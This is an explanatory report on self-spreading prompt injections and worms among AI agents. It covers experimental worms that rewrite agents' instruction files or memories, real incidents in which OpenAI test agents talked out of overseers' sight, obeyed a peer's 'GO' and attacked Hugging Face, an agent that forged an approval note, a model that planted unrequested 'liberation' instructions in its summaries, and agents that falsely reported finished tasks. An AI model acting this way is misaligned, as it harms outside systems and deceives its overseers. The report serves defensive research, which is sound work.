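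The setting also affected infection rates, which fell substantially when the opening prompt said that the agent had joined a network for talking to other agents, even though the virus was the same. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were easier to infect than those with the standard one. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, but mostly because infected agents kept working on the tasks and didn't pass the virus on. This protection is weak because the virus stays in the file.

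The researchers then built a small social network for agents, where a virus had to spread through public posts. Their usual method produced no successful virus there. Agents were more suspicious, and other posts diluted the message. Only a hybrid of persuasion and ordinary code had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. It had to persuade the agent only once, to run a script that overwrote its SOUL.md.

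On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found about 2,000 posts up to March 2026 that seemed designed to spread themselves. One was a request for agents to post in a particular forum, save the request in memory and repeat it in all their future posts. Some agents did post there, but most of the activity came from seven accounts probably controlled by one person, and it died down soon after those accounts stopped. The researchers found no clear case of a virus spreading from agent to agent on the site.

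The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Creating one takes considerable effort, and a virus that works on one model may not work on another. An attacker who can already reach every agent directly has little use for one. The threat could grow if companies run large internal networks in which outsiders can reach the agents with important permissions only through several other agents.

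The researchers' simplest and most effective defence was a short paragraph they added to SOUL.md. It said that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that any request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. The four action viruses then stopped spreading completely. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own SOUL.md.

The researchers next tried to defeat the warning on Haiku 4.5. They tested more than 150 new viruses over 15 rounds of evolution, and none got past the first recipient. A virus that spreads by asking agents to copy it has to include that request in its text, and the warning tells the agent to look for such requests. The researchers caution that a more sophisticated attack might persuade a model to ignore the warning.

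A warning can also come too late or describe the wrong danger. In Vaid's experiments, a warning that named the faulty test worked well on unlabeled cheats, but most agents ignored it once the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat. Many harmful memories also contain no request to pass anything on. Agent A's remark that the nightly backup covered the archive tables contained no such request, so B could follow the warning about mind viruses exactly and still delete the tables.

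## How far can a planted memory travel?

In simulations of people sharing ordinary documents, a planted memory has passed through eight AI assistants in a row. It moves on only if an agent stores the content and reproduces it in something new, and another agent reads the result. Suppose agent B has saved agent A's false claim that B's owner wants every invoice copied to an outside accountant. The claim reaches agent C's memory only if B writes it into something C opens, such as a handover note, and C stores it too.

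As with the mind viruses, an outbreak grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. If ten other agents each read something B writes, four of them find the claim there, and two of those four store it, R is 2.

### The worms of 2024

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a worm made of text, which told each agent to drop its own task, do something for the attacker and pass the text on. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo and worked in a line, each handing its output to the next. When agents saw only part of the message history, an ordinary prompt injection rarely got past the second agent, but the self-copying text could spread further. It still succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw all the messages,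 because it stopped spreading if a single agent failed to pass it on.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen for relevance, recency and an importance score that the model assigned. When the text also led agents to score it as important, it infected everyone in a town of ten in about five turns, and everyone in a town of 20 in about six. Without that addition, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, because the text had to be recalled as well as stored in order to spread.

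*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm named after one that spread across the internet in 1988. It targets email assistants that automatically index incoming mail and search it when they draft a message. A hostile email stays in the index until a search returns it. The model then copies the attack text into the new draft, along with private details from other emails, and the user sends both to somebody else.

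The researchers tested this on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant loaded 20 emails as context, about 20% of its replies and expanded drafts involved retrieving the worm, copying it exactly and leaking private data. Cohen and colleagues therefore expected one new infection for every five emails, assuming that each recipient uses a similar assistant and is not already infected. Retrieval also depended on the worm's opening text. In a test where the assistant loaded 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm 77.1% of the time when the worm opened with a paragraph about Enron, and 19.5% of the time when it opened with greetings.

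A separate test assumed that the text would always be retrieved and followed it through 20 assistants. The text copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop. That rate fell to 40–80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails were in the context. The researchers ran all of these tests in an email program they had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the Morris II work as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as an observation of one spreading uncontrolled on public email systems.

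### Worms that edit an agent's own files

Morris II depended on a search to retrieve it and never controlled the assistant itself. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first called ClawWorm, instead attacks the instruction files of OpenClaw agents. An infected agent in a shared chat persuades another to add two entries to its AGENTS.md. One runs the attacker's command at the start of every session, and the other tells the agent to pass the worm on whenever it writes in a shared channel.

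The worm can travel as a link to a web page, a recommended skill or a direct message containing the full text. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on five models and counted a success only if the victim saved the text, ran the command after a restart and then spread the worm. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, with rates from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. The infected agent could try three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time, and these repeated attempts raised Kimi's rate from 22% after the first attempt to 40%.

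In a second test, the researchers let the worm run along chains of up to five hops. These chains used MiniMax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect.

| What carries the worm | Success rate, all five models | Success rate per hop in chains | Average chain length (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

Web pages and skills carried the worm further than direct messages did because every agent received the same file. A language model reworded direct messages at each hop, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer. The high rate for skills calls for some caution because the researchers installed the skill packages beforehand, which may have skipped the step at which an agent or its owner would have refused them.

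Once the text was in AGENTS.md, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials, passed the worm on in 55% and ran the attacker's command in only 48%. Some agents therefore spread the worm without running the command, and the infection had no visible effect on them.

Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. For MiniMax-M2.5, R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, and the infection nears its peak within seven or eight cycles. The projection assumes that every agent runs the same model, that each is equally likely to meet any other, and that each contact has the success rate of a full trial with three attempts. It shows what could happen under those conditions, but it is a poor forecast for a population in which many agents never share a channel with strangers.

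In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) looked for other places where a worm could persist. They wrote a program that reads an agent framework's source code and traces which saved files end up in the model's context. It found 31 files a worm could use across three frameworks. They didn't name the frameworks while the developers worked on fixes. Lists of pending tasks that the harness rereads on a schedule were among the most useful files to an attacker, because they let the worm run again without anyone doing anything.

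Their worm infected chains of three agents in each framework and crossed from one framework to another through a shared chat. An agent with messaging turned off stored the worm but could not spread it, while an agent with file writing turned off could pass it on but not keep it. There is little evidence on how often the attack works. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance on two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not say how many trials that figure covers.

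### Assistants connected only by documents

All these worms used a channel that the agents or their software already shared. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants without such a channel. Each person has an assistant with a private memory and private files, and the assistants cannot message one another. One user, Alice, asks hers to read a report and later to draft a handover document. She passes the document, which is the only link between the two assistants, to Bob, who asks his own assistant to read it.

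The attacker plants instructions in one document that one assistant will read. The first instruction is to remember something false, such as that the user prefers Coca-Cola, or to adopt a harmful practice, such as repeatedly running the attacker's software. The researchers call this the goal. The other instructions are to repeat the goal in every document the assistant writes and to send each finished document through an outside service run by the attacker. The service adds the full attack text to each document before returning it, so the assistant has to remember only the goal and a short instruction.

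The researchers built 36 test settings, from hospital administration and customer support to party planning. Each had 3 to 12 people and lasted 10 to 20 time steps, in which users asked their assistants to read, write or edit particular files. The assistants ran in OpenClaw with its default memory. For each of four models, the researchers developed one attack template on 12 other settings. They then ran every test setting twice without changing the template, using goals and documents not used in developing it. A language model judged whether each assistant's memory contained the goal.

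Hop 1 in the table is infection by the original document, and hop 2 is infection by a document that an infected assistant wrote.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Assistants that also stored how to spread it | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
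| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

The attack easily infected the first assistant on every model, but how far it spread after that varied by model. Most of the goals, however, were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers repeated the test using only goals that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records, the attack reached 27% of Luna assistants and got to hop 4 in 8% of runs. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it still reached 91% of assistants.

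### How long a chain survives

Let S(h) be the share of runs in which the goal reaches at least hop h. If a chain has the same probability p of continuing after every hop, then

S(h) = S(1) p^(h−1)

For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) is 0.80 and the researchers estimate p at 0.71. The formula gives S(2) = 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 and S(3) = 0.80 × 0.71² = 0.40, which match the table. The surviving share halves about every two hops, since log(1/2) / log(0.71) ≈ 2. By hop 8, about 7% of runs would still have a live chain. Kimi K2.6 has a p of 0.84, so its surviving share halves about every four hops.

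At hop 4 the formula gives 0.29 for Luna, but the researchers observed 0.24. A gap like this can arise when a simulation stops while a chain could still continue. For example, an assistant may have just put the goal into a report that nobody has had time to open. Group size can also cause a gap, because no chain can reach a fourth assistant in a group of three people, however easily the text spreads. Counting these chains as failures makes the attack look weaker than it is.

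The researchers therefore treated a chain as cut off, and not as stopped, if every assistant was infected or if the run ended within three time steps of the last hop. They chose three because 90% of hops followed the previous one within that time. They then estimated

p = (onward hops) / (onward hops + chains that stopped with time to spare)

Suppose ten chains make 20 onward hops in total, and the simulation ends before four of them stop. The estimate is 20/26, or 0.77. Counting all ten as stopped would give 20/30, or 0.67.

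The correction matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because 65 of its 69 chains were still active when the run ended. The researchers estimate its p at 0.98 and calculate that 85% of its chains would still be active at hop 7. Only four chains stopped during the run, so these figures are good evidence that the attack rarely died out early but weaker evidence about what happens many hops later.

### Why a few documents cause most infections

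To let chains run longer, the researchers built three settings with 30 people and up to 60 time steps, and planted three hostile documents in each. The attack reached 90–100% of assistants on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 77–97% on Kimi K2.6 and 60–80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The longest chain was eight hops and occurred on Kimi.

These figures are high partly because of how the researchers set up the sharing. Most assistants were within three hops of a planted document, and every assistant could be reached through at least two separate documents. A real firm might have whole departments that never exchange files.

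The number of infected assistants grew at a steady rate of about one every two time steps because there was a shortage of infected documents to read, not of assistants that would store the goal after reading one. In the 36 smaller settings, an uninfected assistant that read an infected document stored the goal 69% of the time on Luna and every time on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But only 18–55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Infected assistants on Luna and Kimi often wrote documents that didn't mention the goal.

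When exposure limits an attack's spread, the spread depends heavily on how many readers each document has. Across the 12 large runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its run. Assistants with many readers were about as easy to infect as those with few. Among assistants with at least five tasks, the attack eventually infected 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few.

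In one run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an assistant wrote an infected document at step 5. Over the next 41 steps, the document infected 14 assistants directly. Those 14 and the assistants infected through them accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. The researchers had to infer who infected whom from the order in which assistants read files, but the inferred source document was infected in 23 of the 24 cases they could check. Luna's outbreaks were more even, with no assistant infecting more than three others.

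This also explains why clearing one agent's memory does not end an outbreak. If B's owner deletes the false claim about invoices, the handover notes that B has already written still contain it. C can pick it up from them next month, and so can B if it rereads its own notes. An owner who wants to end an outbreak therefore has to find the documents as well as the memories. The study reports no run in which someone cleaned a memory, but it does show that documents can remain a source of infection after an agent's part in spreading them is over. One line of infection stopped for 23 time steps and then infected five more assistants. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted document resisted it, but the file went on to three others, whose infections led to 25 of the run's 28.

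### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is the outside service, which repairs the attack text after every hop and so prevents the copying errors that degraded AgentWorm's direct messages. The researchers reply that the assistant itself spreads the attack, since it writes the goal and the instruction into its draft before it contacts the service. That is fair, but the repairs still affect how far the attack travels.

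The researchers used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to test a version of the attack with no service. It fully infected 21% of assistants, and reached hop 2 in 30% of runs and hop 4 in 5%. The decline happened mainly because assistants left the attack out, not because they paraphrased it badly. Assistants that had it in memory omitted it from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The attack spread best where people routinely pass on structured briefings, reaching hop 2 in half of the healthcare runs but only a tenth of the personal productivity runs. The researchers put little effort into improving this version, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

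Defenders can stop an attack that relies on a service by having the harness allow connections only to approved addresses, but OpenClaw lets agents reach any public address by default. If nothing blocks the connection, the attacker can also use the infection to steal files. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent the service at least one document.

All the assistants in each simulation also ran on the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. In an ordinary exchange between firms, Alice's assistant might run on one company's model and Bob's on another's. The text would then have to work on both models, which the study did not test. Zha and Wang got a worm to spread across different frameworks, but spreading between frameworks is a separate problem from spreading between models.

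Nothing checked what the assistants saved, either. In a later test, an off-the-shelf classifier flagged all 104 infected memory files and none of 104 ordinary ones. However, the researchers had not designed the attack to get past such a check, and the classifier missed four out of five false beliefs that came without an instruction. Such a belief is less likely to spread, because the assistant has no instruction to repeat it, but it can still mislead the assistant that holds it.

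The attack cost more to develop against stronger models. An AI agent, with some human guidance, searched for a template that reached hop 2 in more than half of its test runs. The search took 109 simulations and $1.71 of model use for GPT-OSS-120B. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 simulations and $198.58, not counting the cost of the searching agent. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 simulations, when the success rate was about 20%, and did not try the strongest assistants available.

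They conclude that robustness makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it. The results for Luna support this, since the success rate of attacks against it stayed near zero for well over a thousand simulations before it began to climb. But one model's results don't show whether the rate would also rise for Grok or a stronger model. For models like Luna, a cost of $200 will not deter a criminal. Self-copying text can even arise without anyone intending to write a worm. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that such injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, although OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

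### Why two studies judge the danger differently

Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied agents that openly try to convert one another, called the threat real but currently limited. *Share-Borne AI Virus* calls its attack dangerous and recommends treating shared files and memories as part of a system's security boundary. Both teams found text that spreads, so they disagree mostly about which obstacles an attacker will face.

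In the first study, an agent had to persuade an unfamiliar agent by telling it about an ideology or asking it to rewrite its identity file, and either approach gave the other agent a reason to be suspicious. In the document study, the user had already asked the assistant to read the file, and the published template presented its demands as a house style for documents. After that, the assistant only had to keep adding a few lines to its work, without convincing anyone, and the attacker's service corrected the assistant's mistakes.

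The choice of models also widened the gap between the studies' results. In the first study, the most advanced models tended to be harder to infect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the ideology of AI supremacy. This supported the milder conclusion. The document study tested no Claude model. Its most alarming figures come from its two most easily infected models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Luna's results for harmful goals are closer to what the findings of Papadopoulos and colleagues would suggest.

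The teams also gave different weight to defences. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning made agents almost immune, which is a good reason to call the threat limited. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested OpenClaw, a popular harness, with its default settings, which include no such warning or check. The same warning might well work on infected documents, because they also contain requests to pass something on, but neither team tried it. Until someone does, the milder verdict applies to agents whose owners have prepared them for this kind of attack, and the harsher one to OpenClaw with its default settings.

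## What has happened when working agents left notes for one another?

In 2026, agents in separate OpenAI training and test runs began leaving notes for one another in shared software, although OpenAI meant to keep most of them apart. No outsider had planted the notes, which saved the agents work but also spread a harmful false belief and helped draw hundreds of agents into an attack on another company.

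### How the notes became a message board

The agents worked in sandboxes and could install software through Artifactory, a package manager OpenAI hosted. Many used the same login. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what followed.

On 8 May an agent that could not reach the files it needed for its task tried to get onto the internet and accidentally wrote a file to Artifactory. On 12 May another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note asking for it. The next day other agents began finding such notes, and in time they added their own. The shared login let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

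OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent wrote a note as external memory, and another found it and inferred that it could use the same place to collaborate. When OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs behind the main model involved, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

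In early July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also cleared the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had made a new board, this time by writing their messages as folder names. A model that has learned to leave notes can start again after a shared store is cleared.

Most of the agents on the new board were stuck. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agent that founded the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

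*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the board's activity up to 13 July. The investigators work at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had to use AI agents, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. They checked samples by hand and warn that some errors probably remain, so their percentages are approximate.

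### What the notes were worth

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget left. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research, and posted a file of its findings. The newcomer saw from the file that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, and decided it didn't need to repeat the inspection, which is the kind of duplicated work that shared memories are supposed to prevent.

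By this time agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But the founder passed on a mistaken claim that the scorer would reject any flag an agent had not obtained through the intended flaw. Agents had got this from the published ExploitGym paper, and it was true of the published test, but OpenAI's own version had no such check. The claim was wrong in the same way as agent A's remark about the nightly backup.

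Agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, the newcomer began assigning other agents to look for ways around a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. The same search led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

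Agents did correct some errors on the board. Their sandboxes occasionally reset without warning, and one agent suggested that a memory shortage was the cause. Others reported resets when memory was plentiful, and the theory lost support. When another agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets, its peers soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Many agents could test these claims against their own experience, but none could look inside the scorer, which may be why the false belief about it survived.

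Agents also passed on warnings. One told the others to stop an experiment on their own tool systems after the agents trying it had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused this.

The agents developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. Some agents looked for security flaws, some searched for login details, and others handled messages and coordination. They offered their expertise in exchange for help and agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. This did not always work, and some agents complained on the board that others had ignored their requests to pause.

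The agents also exchanged code. The investigators found at least 5,855 shared files, most of them compressed archives, and many agents had scripts for importing them. Nearly a hundred agents tried to fake entries in their own transcripts using techniques other agents had developed, even though a failed attempt could disable the agent.

### The agent that waited for "GO"

In the clearest example of misplaced trust, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused because it reasoned, correctly, that its task covered only the test target and that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent described this as "GO authorization" and went ahead.

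Its peer had no authority to approve anything at Hugging Face. The message contained no new facts about whether the action was allowed, but it was worded as an approval, and the deadline left little time to think. OpenAI concludes that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents".

Agents could also pressure one another. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay. A peer told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent mentioned fairness and the value to others in its reasoning, and appears to have run the experiment.

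Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% joined it. Obedience to peers explains only part of this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but the labels suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own task. Others' participation also made it easier to set doubts aside. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Vaid's agents had similarly treated a teammate's cheat that was accepted as permission to cheat.

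Some agents declined to take part in the break-in. OpenAI quotes one that read about it and called it "clearly unethical". Another agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent obeyed. So a message from a peer could restrain an agent as well as encourage it. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the login details used in the attack. In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

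The board could not show who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action. Soon afterwards, some agents began attaching digital signatures, which let others check that a message came from the same agent that had claimed the name earlier. At least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages. One recipient considered whether to verify a signature, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on "signed" authority. Even a valid signature would have shown only which agent sent the message, not that the agent had the right to approve an attack.

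OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions when they meet "persuasive peers" or exposed passwords. It is also changing its grading to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken. That may matter as much as teaching distrust, since most agents that looked for help did so because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI has not yet shown how well the training works.

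The incident is a poor guide to how OpenAI's public products behave, because the company had switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later tested the models with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

### A German wiki and a forged approval

OpenAI's agents also wrote to websites outside the company. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after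 Reuters reported it, and then described it as misalignment.

The notes on OpenAI's internal board seem to have been mostly sincere, but an agent in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute left a deliberately false one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, summarises the institute's report on tests it ran from 25 to 28 July. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge and seems to have mistaken a real open-source project for part of it. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code, then left a message for the next AI agent to read. It made the message look as if it came from an automated system and wrote that the change had been approved and was waiting to be merged.

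The attack failed, and a person warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent was exploiting the trust that a later reader might place in a record of earlier work, as hackerbot-claw did when it tried to get an AI reviewer to post a false approval. In this case, though, no human attacker had chosen the target. The institute had given the agent internet access and turned off the developer's cybersecurity filters, but it had not asked the agent to attack a real project.

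### Agents in a shared laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how such problems arise in a more ordinary setting, among personal assistants. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to OpenClaw agents and tried to make them fail. Four of the named agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a virtual machine and lasting memory, and most had email accounts. They shared chat servers with other agents and with people who did not own them.

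The agents could edit their own instruction files, so an outsider without access to an agent's machine could still change its standing guidance by persuading it to edit those files.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners and spread unsafe practices and libellous claims to other agents. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Such false reports are a particular problem for shared notes. If an agent writes in a handover file that it has deleted a confidential document, the next agent has no obvious reason to look for the document.

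Other attempts failed. For example, agents recognised a prompt injection broadcast to them as a policy violation. They also coordinated with one another over a suspicious request to look through their configuration files, so contact between agents can spread warnings as well as bad habits.

The researchers chose this method to find kinds of failure, for which a single example is enough. The method cannot show how often failures would occur, because the participants were trying to cause them and the agents had few restrictions. People started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely pursued goals on their own, even when told to, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. The results therefore show more about how agents respond to people and messages than about how they organise themselves.

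### Injections on Moltbook

Moltbook opened to agents in late January 2026 and had 2.6 million registered within weeks. An early *Moltbook Risk Assessment* flagged 506 posts, 2.6% of those it examined, as containing prompt injections. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says the assessment covered the site's first 72 hours, and that some of the text could push agents to upvote posts, follow accounts or send commands to other software.

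The figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many agents read the posts or obeyed them. It also depends on what the researchers counted as an injection. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), for example, searched for attacks by matching text patterns, which can flag a post that merely discusses an attack and miss an attack that is worded unusually.

Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reports much higher rates of 18.85% in a first sample of 47,735 items and 10.07% in a larger one of 137,014. Keane attributes the difference to when the samples were taken and to one very active account. But the first sample's 4,209 injections are only 8.8% of its 47,735 items, so the 18.85% must have been calculated from a smaller number of items, which the abstract does not give. As a share of all items, injections did not fall between the two samples.

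Researchers at the security company Zenity tested how agents responded to posts on Moltbook that linked to a website the researchers controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 different agent addresses had visited the site, according to The Decoder. Posts that told a story worked, while crude prompt injections did not. The researchers deliberately asked agents only to open a link, a small step that an agent might take for good reasons. The test shows that a public post can reach many agents quickly, but it doesn't show that the same agents would have run a script or changed their memory.

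There is no good evidence that hostile text spread from one agent to the next on Moltbook, and Papadopoulos and colleagues saw no clear case of it. Attackers were trying from Moltbook's first days, but there is little sign that they had lasting success.

### Text that a model writes to itself

The summary an agent writes when it condenses a long task to free up context is also a note to a later reader. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, when writing such summaries, some models in training had added instructions that nobody had given them.

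In an example that Willison quotes, a model was adding a feature to web software. It summarised its work normally, then added a paragraph of "additional instructions". In it, the model wrote that the reader was free of the roles that bind other chatbots, did not answer to corporations or governments, and need not be subservient to the user. The model then went back to the programming task and never mentioned the instructions. A later summary left them out, and OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour. OpenAI says this happened extremely rarely, and in a separate training run from the one that produced its Astra model.

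The example did no known harm, but a common defence would have missed it. A harness that accepts text because the agent wrote it would have accepted this paragraph. Checking the sender's interests would not have helped either, because the agent and its later self had the same task and the same user. To catch the problem, somebody would have had to compare the summary with what had happened in the session.

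Self-copying injections emerged in OpenAI's training, but OpenAI saw no effect from them outside simulated tools. In July 2026 Willison described a similar attack that works in an ordinary product, Microsoft's writing assistant Copilot for Word. The attack, by Håkon Måløy, hides instructions in a source document. These can lead Copilot to alter the user's draft and copy the instructions into it, so that the draft passes them on to the next document made from it. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix before Måløy published, but no measure yet covers every form of the attack.

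### How common are such events?

The OpenAI incident gives a rough estimate, for one unusual setting, of how many agents use shared notes and how many of those go along with the group. The company launched at least tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and 1,200 of them, probably no more than about 6%, used the main message board. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. That share might be much lower for agents with solvable tasks and ordinary safeguards, but nobody has measured it.

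In the British tests, investigators found 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Most did not involve a note to another agent, and the tests ran with the filters off. Neither figure applies to an office where agents share project files.

Published cases are also a biased sample. Companies and researchers report what they notice and choose to disclose, and dramatic failures attract more attention than the many times one agent's notes help another. Harmless exchanges are probably far more common than these accounts suggest. But harmful ones can go unrecorded too. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning was not running on the July tests, and the company estimates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The posts on the German wiki came to light partly because the site had kept its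 edit history. Many other places where an agent can leave a file keep no such history.

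## Can inspection show that a file is safe?

Inspection can lower the chance that a file is harmful, and for some simple formats it can rule out particular harms. But it cannot show that an arbitrary file is safe. A short proof from 1984 shows this for programs. Text raises different problems because its effect depends on which model reads it, for what task, and what else is in the context.

### Why no scanner can catch every virus

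Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can always tell whether another program is a virus. In the proof, a virus is a program that copies its own code into other programs when it runs.

Suppose such a program exists, and call it D. Given any program, D eventually outputs "virus" or "not a virus", and it never makes a mistake. Someone could then write a program V that contains a copy of D and works as follows:

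1. V runs D on V's own code.
2. If D outputs "virus", V stops and does nothing else.
3. If D outputs "not a virus", V copies itself into another program.

If D outputs "virus", V infects nothing, so V is not a virus and D is wrong. If D outputs "not a virus", V infects another program, so V is a virus and D is wrong again. Both cases contradict the assumption that D never makes a mistake, so D cannot exist.

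The argument also works if V deletes files or sends out passwords instead of copying itself. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish. Given any program P, one can build a second program that runs P without letting it change real files, then infects a file once P has finished. This second program is a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program finishes, so no such detector can exist.

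### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that every scanner must misjudge some program, but not how often it will misjudge the programs people actually receive. Cohen pointed out that a scanner can catch a particular virus by looking for something distinctive, such as its first line, but the virus's author can change that line. No program can detect certain self-modifying viruses without error, even if it only has to detect one of them.

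A scanner can reduce either missed viruses or false alarms by allowing more of the other. As Evans notes, a scanner that flags every file will never miss a virus. This is the same as refusing every file by default, which protects the recipient without any analysis but also loses every good file. Makers of commercial scanners accept some missed viruses because customers won't put up with constant false alarms.

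A monitor could instead watch a program while it runs and block harmful actions. Cohen doubted that this could be exact either, because harmless programs also do what viruses do. For example, a compiler that builds a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect monitor, provided someone can define precisely which actions are malicious. That is difficult when the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Agent B's deletion of the archive tables looked like any deletion its user had asked for.

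Restricted formats offer a firmer guarantee. In another 1984 text, Cohen listed systems without "general interpretation of information" among the few that could be protected from viruses. In such a system, data cannot act as a program. He didn't think this was practical for most computing, but it can work for a single file. For example, a program can check that a file follows the rules of safetensors, a format for trained models. Loading a file that passes will not run code unless the program that opens it has a flaw.

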